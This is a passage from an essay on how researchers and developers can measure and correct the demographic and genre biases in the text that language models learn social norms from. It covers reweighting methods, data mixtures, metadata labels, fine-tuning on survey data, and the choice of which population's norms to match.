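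Other methods try to identify the training examples that made a model produce an output. *TRAK* (2023) applied one of them to facts that a model could state only after fine-tuning, and tested whether it found the texts that expressed those facts. Such methods address cause more directly, but Liu and colleagues consider the classic version too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. A norm may also have no small set of sources, since a model can learn it from many texts that each hint at it.

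An earlier approach traces changes in the text itself, without using a language model's answers. In *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how positively New York Times articles presented public figures in moral terms. When a person's score changed suddenly, they sorted the articles into topics and removed one topic at a time. They identified the source as the topic whose removal brought the score closest to its earlier level. The method traced a fall in Bill Clinton's score in early 1998 to a topic with the words "lawyer", "Starr" and "Lewinsky".

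Ramezani and colleagues make few claims about causes, and in this case the articles were presumably reporting a scandal, not causing it. But researchers could apply the same procedure to genres instead of topics. If a corpus seems to show that people became more anxious after 2000, researchers could remove fiction, then memoirs, then self-help, and see whether the rise disappears. This would test whether a change in the mix of books caused it.

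### Post-stratification and raking

Once researchers know which groups a corpus over-represents, they can reweight it. The simplest method, post-stratification, gives every document from a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the corpus

In the earlier example of two equal groups, group A wrote 90% of the passages about engagements. For a corpus of 1,000 passages, the weights are:

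| | Passages | Weight of each | Share after weighting | Passages that approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 0.56 | 50% | 60% |
| Group B | 100 | 5 | 50% | 30% |

The correction lowers the estimated approval rate from 0.57 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The true rate is 0.60, because 80% of group A and 40% of group B approve. The correction therefore increases the error from 0.03 to 0.15.

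The original error of −0.03 is the sum of a selection error of +0.12 and a measurement error of −0.15, with the measurement error weighted by population shares. Reweighting removes the selection error and leaves the measurement error. This always helps if the two errors have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, as here, it helps only when the selection error is more than twice the size of the measurement error. Researchers can't check this condition from the corpus alone, because they need to know what the groups really think.

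To post-stratify by several characteristics at once, researchers need to know the size of every combination in the population. They may know how many women and how many people under 40 it contains, but not how many women under 40. Raking avoids this problem by adjusting one characteristic at a time. Suppose a corpus has 700 documents by men and 300 by women. Authors under 40 wrote 400 of the documents, including 100 by women. The target is half women and half under 40. Researchers first weight the documents so that men and women count equally, then adjust those weights so that the two age groups do. The second adjustment raises men's share to 51%, so they repeat both steps until the shares are close to the targets.

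Large weights have a cost in precision. Statisticians measure it by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here Σw is the sum of all the documents' weights and Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 passages, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360. Discarding 800 of group A's passages would also balance the groups, but it would leave only 200 passages. If group B had written just one of the 1,000, the effective sample size would be about 4, because half the estimate would depend on a single passage.

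*PoSSUM* (2025), a method for polling social media users with language models, uses multilevel regression with post-stratification to handle groups with little data. A statistical model estimates each small group's opinion partly from similar groups, and researchers then weight the estimates by population. This makes the results steadier, but less reliable if the small group's opinions differ from those of the groups used to estimate them. The method still can't recover opinions that people leave out of their posts.

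### Reweighting Twitter by county

*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2019) tests whether reweighting online text makes it reflect a population more accurately. The researchers used posts by 6 million Twitter users in 2,041 US counties to predict each county's deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and share of adults in poor or fair health. Software estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from their language, and the researchers weighted the users so that each county's sample matched its census figures.

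Without reweighting, the correlation between predictions and actual figures averaged 0.640.

| Characteristics used for weighting | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 |

Correcting for age hurt the results most, even though Twitter users are younger than the public. Giorgi and colleagues attribute this partly to the software's age estimates, which clustered too closely around the average age of the people it had learned from. It put the typical county's median user at 22, whereas survey data suggested about 29. They also point to small samples. Some counties had as few as 100 users, so a few who appeared older received very large weights.

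The team stretched the estimated ages and incomes to match national figures for Twitter users, merged groups that had too few people, and moved the most extreme weights closer to 1. With these changes, the share of variation that the predictions explained rose by an average of 17.8% over the unweighted version, and by 53% for life satisfaction. The team chose the settings that worked best on these four tasks, so the gain might be smaller on others.

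An earlier study they cite weighted users by gender and race and improved 20 of 27 predictions, but only in the 100 most populous counties, where data are plentiful. So reweighting can work when the groups are large and the labels are reasonably accurate. The Twitter researchers could also train their predictions on real county figures, which researchers estimating a norm often lack. The statistical model could then learn, for instance, which words go with poor health even if few people mention being ill. This can compensate for some measurement error.

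### Mixtures that developers choose

Developers already reweight their training text, but for other reasons. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey the methods. One common rule, used mostly to balance languages, raises each source's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new share = p^(1/T) / Σp^(1/T)

When T is 1, the shares stay the same, and as T grows they become more equal. Two multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5, used a T of 3.33. If one source had 10% of the text and another had 90%, that setting would raise the smaller source's share to 34%.

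In pretraining, a developer gives a document more weight by showing it to the model more often. To balance the two groups in the example without increasing total training, the developer would use each of group B's passages five times and leave out nearly half of group A's. Chen and colleagues warn that repeating scarce text too often leads to overfitting, in which a model learns the particular texts too closely. Some developers therefore cap the number of repeats, which limits how far they can raise the share of a group that wrote very little.

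More elaborate methods search for the mixture that produces the best model, which Chen and colleagues describe as minimizing the error on chosen test material. Training a full model on every candidate mixture would be too expensive, so developers train many tiny ones and extrapolate. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million weights for each set of categories they tested.

The result depends on the test material, which usually measures skill. *LinMix* (2026) chose mixtures for science questions and everyday reasoning, and *Olmix* (2026) judges mixtures by performance on tests. Neither aims to match a population, so there is no reason to expect their mixtures to reduce an error in norms.

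A developer could use the same search to find the mixture that produces the small models that best predict survey answers. But models that small may be too poor at reading comprehension for their answers to reveal much about the text. A mixture could also match the survey because errors happen to cancel, as they nearly do in the two-group example, and then fail on a question where they don't cancel.

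Quality filters usually judge all pages by one standard, which shifts the mix of genres. Wettig and colleagues also tried fixing each category's share first and then picking the best pages within it. This raised the average test score from 54.2% with the filter alone to 56.2%. They had tuned the shares to the tests, so a mixture chosen to represent people might not do as well. But a developer could use the method to keep a fixed share of personal stories while removing badly written ones.

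### Adding texts and labeling their sources

Reweighting cannot help a group with no texts in the corpus. If shop clerks' letters are missing, somebody has to find and scan them, and a developer has to accept them despite privacy rules that would normally remove them. Scanning can correct selection error for groups whose writing survives. Adding letters may also reduce measurement error if people wrote more frankly to their families than for publication, though letter writers leave things out too.

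Developers can also label each document with its source during pretraining, so that the model learns which sources say what. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text, then dropped the addresses near the end of training so the model would work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses speed up training, but labels for topic, format and quality had no noticeable effect on speed.

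In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether such labels help a model keep different places apart. They trained models on English-language news from four continents, with or without a header giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, changing the country named in the header each time. They counted how often a model's preference shifted towards the right answer for both countries in a pair.

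A model with 3 billion weights did this for 21.4% of pairs when trained without headers and 24.1% when trained with them. A model with 1 billion weights gained less, 1.7 points. Most of the effect therefore came from naming the country in the header during the test, and training with headers added a little. The larger model also gained 5.1 points on a test of social norms in different countries.

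Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models without text from one continent. These models were worse at predicting that continent's news, with or without labels. Labels can help a model organize the text it has, but they can't make up for missing text. The team suggests that labels for date, or for whether a text is from a book or a web page, might work the same way, but they tested only labels for place.

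Date labels would have to be reliable. If a catalog listed a reprint under its original date, or a whole series under the date it began, the model would learn the wrong period. Labels may also make models worse at handling short prompts. The models that Higuchi and colleagues trained with labels needed longer prompts to do well, and many people ask a chatbot about manners in a single sentence, without saying which country or decade they mean.

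### Training on survey answers

A developer can also train a model directly on the survey results. Unlike reweighting, this can correct measurement error in what people approve of, because the data are what people told an interviewer, not what they published. Pollsters have usually also weighted the answers to match the population.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. For each question, the training data gave the fraction of people in a group, such as those living in the South, who chose each answer. Training penalized the models for giving a low probability to an answer that many people in the group had chosen. The researchers then tested the models on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

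The distance between the predicted and actual answers depends on how much of the distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, fine-tuning reduced this distance from 0.160 to 0.096. Guessing every answer equally often gave 0.208, and random samples of real respondents differed from the full set of respondents by 0.033. Fine-tuning therefore removed about half of the avoidable error, on questions the model hadn't trained on.

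Other survey training has made models more accurate about the typical answer but worse at representing disagreement. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of people from 12 countries and asked them to predict each person's answers to the World Values Survey. The most accurate model, which had been fine-tuned on other questions from the survey, was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for always giving the most common answer to each question. Its answers varied only half as much as people's. They varied just 11% as much for Nigeria, and 70% to 87% as much for Western, industrialized countries.

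Much of this loss occurred before the survey training. The base model's answers varied 22% more than people's, and ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers cut the variation to 59% of the human level. The survey training then reduced it further. One likely reason Suh and colleagues got a different result is that they trained the model to match the full distribution of a group's answers, whereas Ziaei trained it to pick one person's answer. But when Ziaei rewarded a smaller model for matching the distribution, its answers still varied only 21% as much as people's.

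*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that fine-tuning on the World Values Survey alone did little to adapt models to different cultures and reduced their factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of how people should behave in particular situations produced clearer differences between cultures. These descriptions are closer than survey answers to what novels and advice columns provide, so survey data may work best alongside text.

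Surveys also have gaps. They rarely cover rules that nobody disputes, and they can't show how often people really litter or arrive late, because respondents may not know or may not admit it. A model that predicts survey answers well may still give advice that doesn't reflect them.

### Choosing whose norms to match

All these corrections need a target, and choosing one isn't purely technical. A corpus weighted to match American adults would still misrepresent a chatbot's users in Nigeria. Weighting every adult in the world equally would give India and China about a third of the total, and users in Norway might find the result no more familiar. A developer could instead match the model's own users, but this would leave out people who can't afford the model or don't want it. The target also needs a date. American support for same-sex marriage has grown so much since 2008 that a model matched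 to that year's public would be badly out of date.

Developers now set the target when they choose tests and filters, often without intending to. A model has to get its assumptions about manners from somewhere, and a survey is a good source because outsiders can check a published poll more easily than the preferences of a company's staff or of whoever wrote the most web pages. Accurate information about majority opinion can also correct people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. The landlords who underestimated one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples might have learned of their mistake from a model that used such a survey.

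Copying the majority's judgments is harder to defend than reporting them. Majorities can be unjust, and a model that took its moral views from the American majority of 2008 would have opposed same-sex marriage. Minority views may also disappear from the model's answers. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that bringing models closer to a culture's survey answers made the models' responses less diverse, and described the risk of marginalizing minorities as severe.

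Even accurate information about what most people do can make people behave worse. Visitors to the littered parking garage dropped more handbills than those who found it clean, and a chatbot that tells users how many people litter could have the same effect. Withholding the figure would leave users misinformed, but the chatbot could report it and add that most people disapprove of littering.

For these reasons, the case for matching a model's answers to a population's views is strongest when a user asks what people think. A good answer would give the majority's view and the size of the minority, which requires training on the full distribution of opinion, not just the most common answer. When a user asks what to do, public opinion is relevant but shouldn't determine the answer. Someone deciding whether to break off an unhappy engagement may want to know how the neighbors will react but still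 have good reasons to ignore them.

Historians need a model of 1913 to reproduce the prejudices of its period in their true proportions, including those that a developer would rightly train out of an assistant. No survey recorded those proportions, so historians can correct the model's mix of sources but can't measure how far the sources differ from what people believed.
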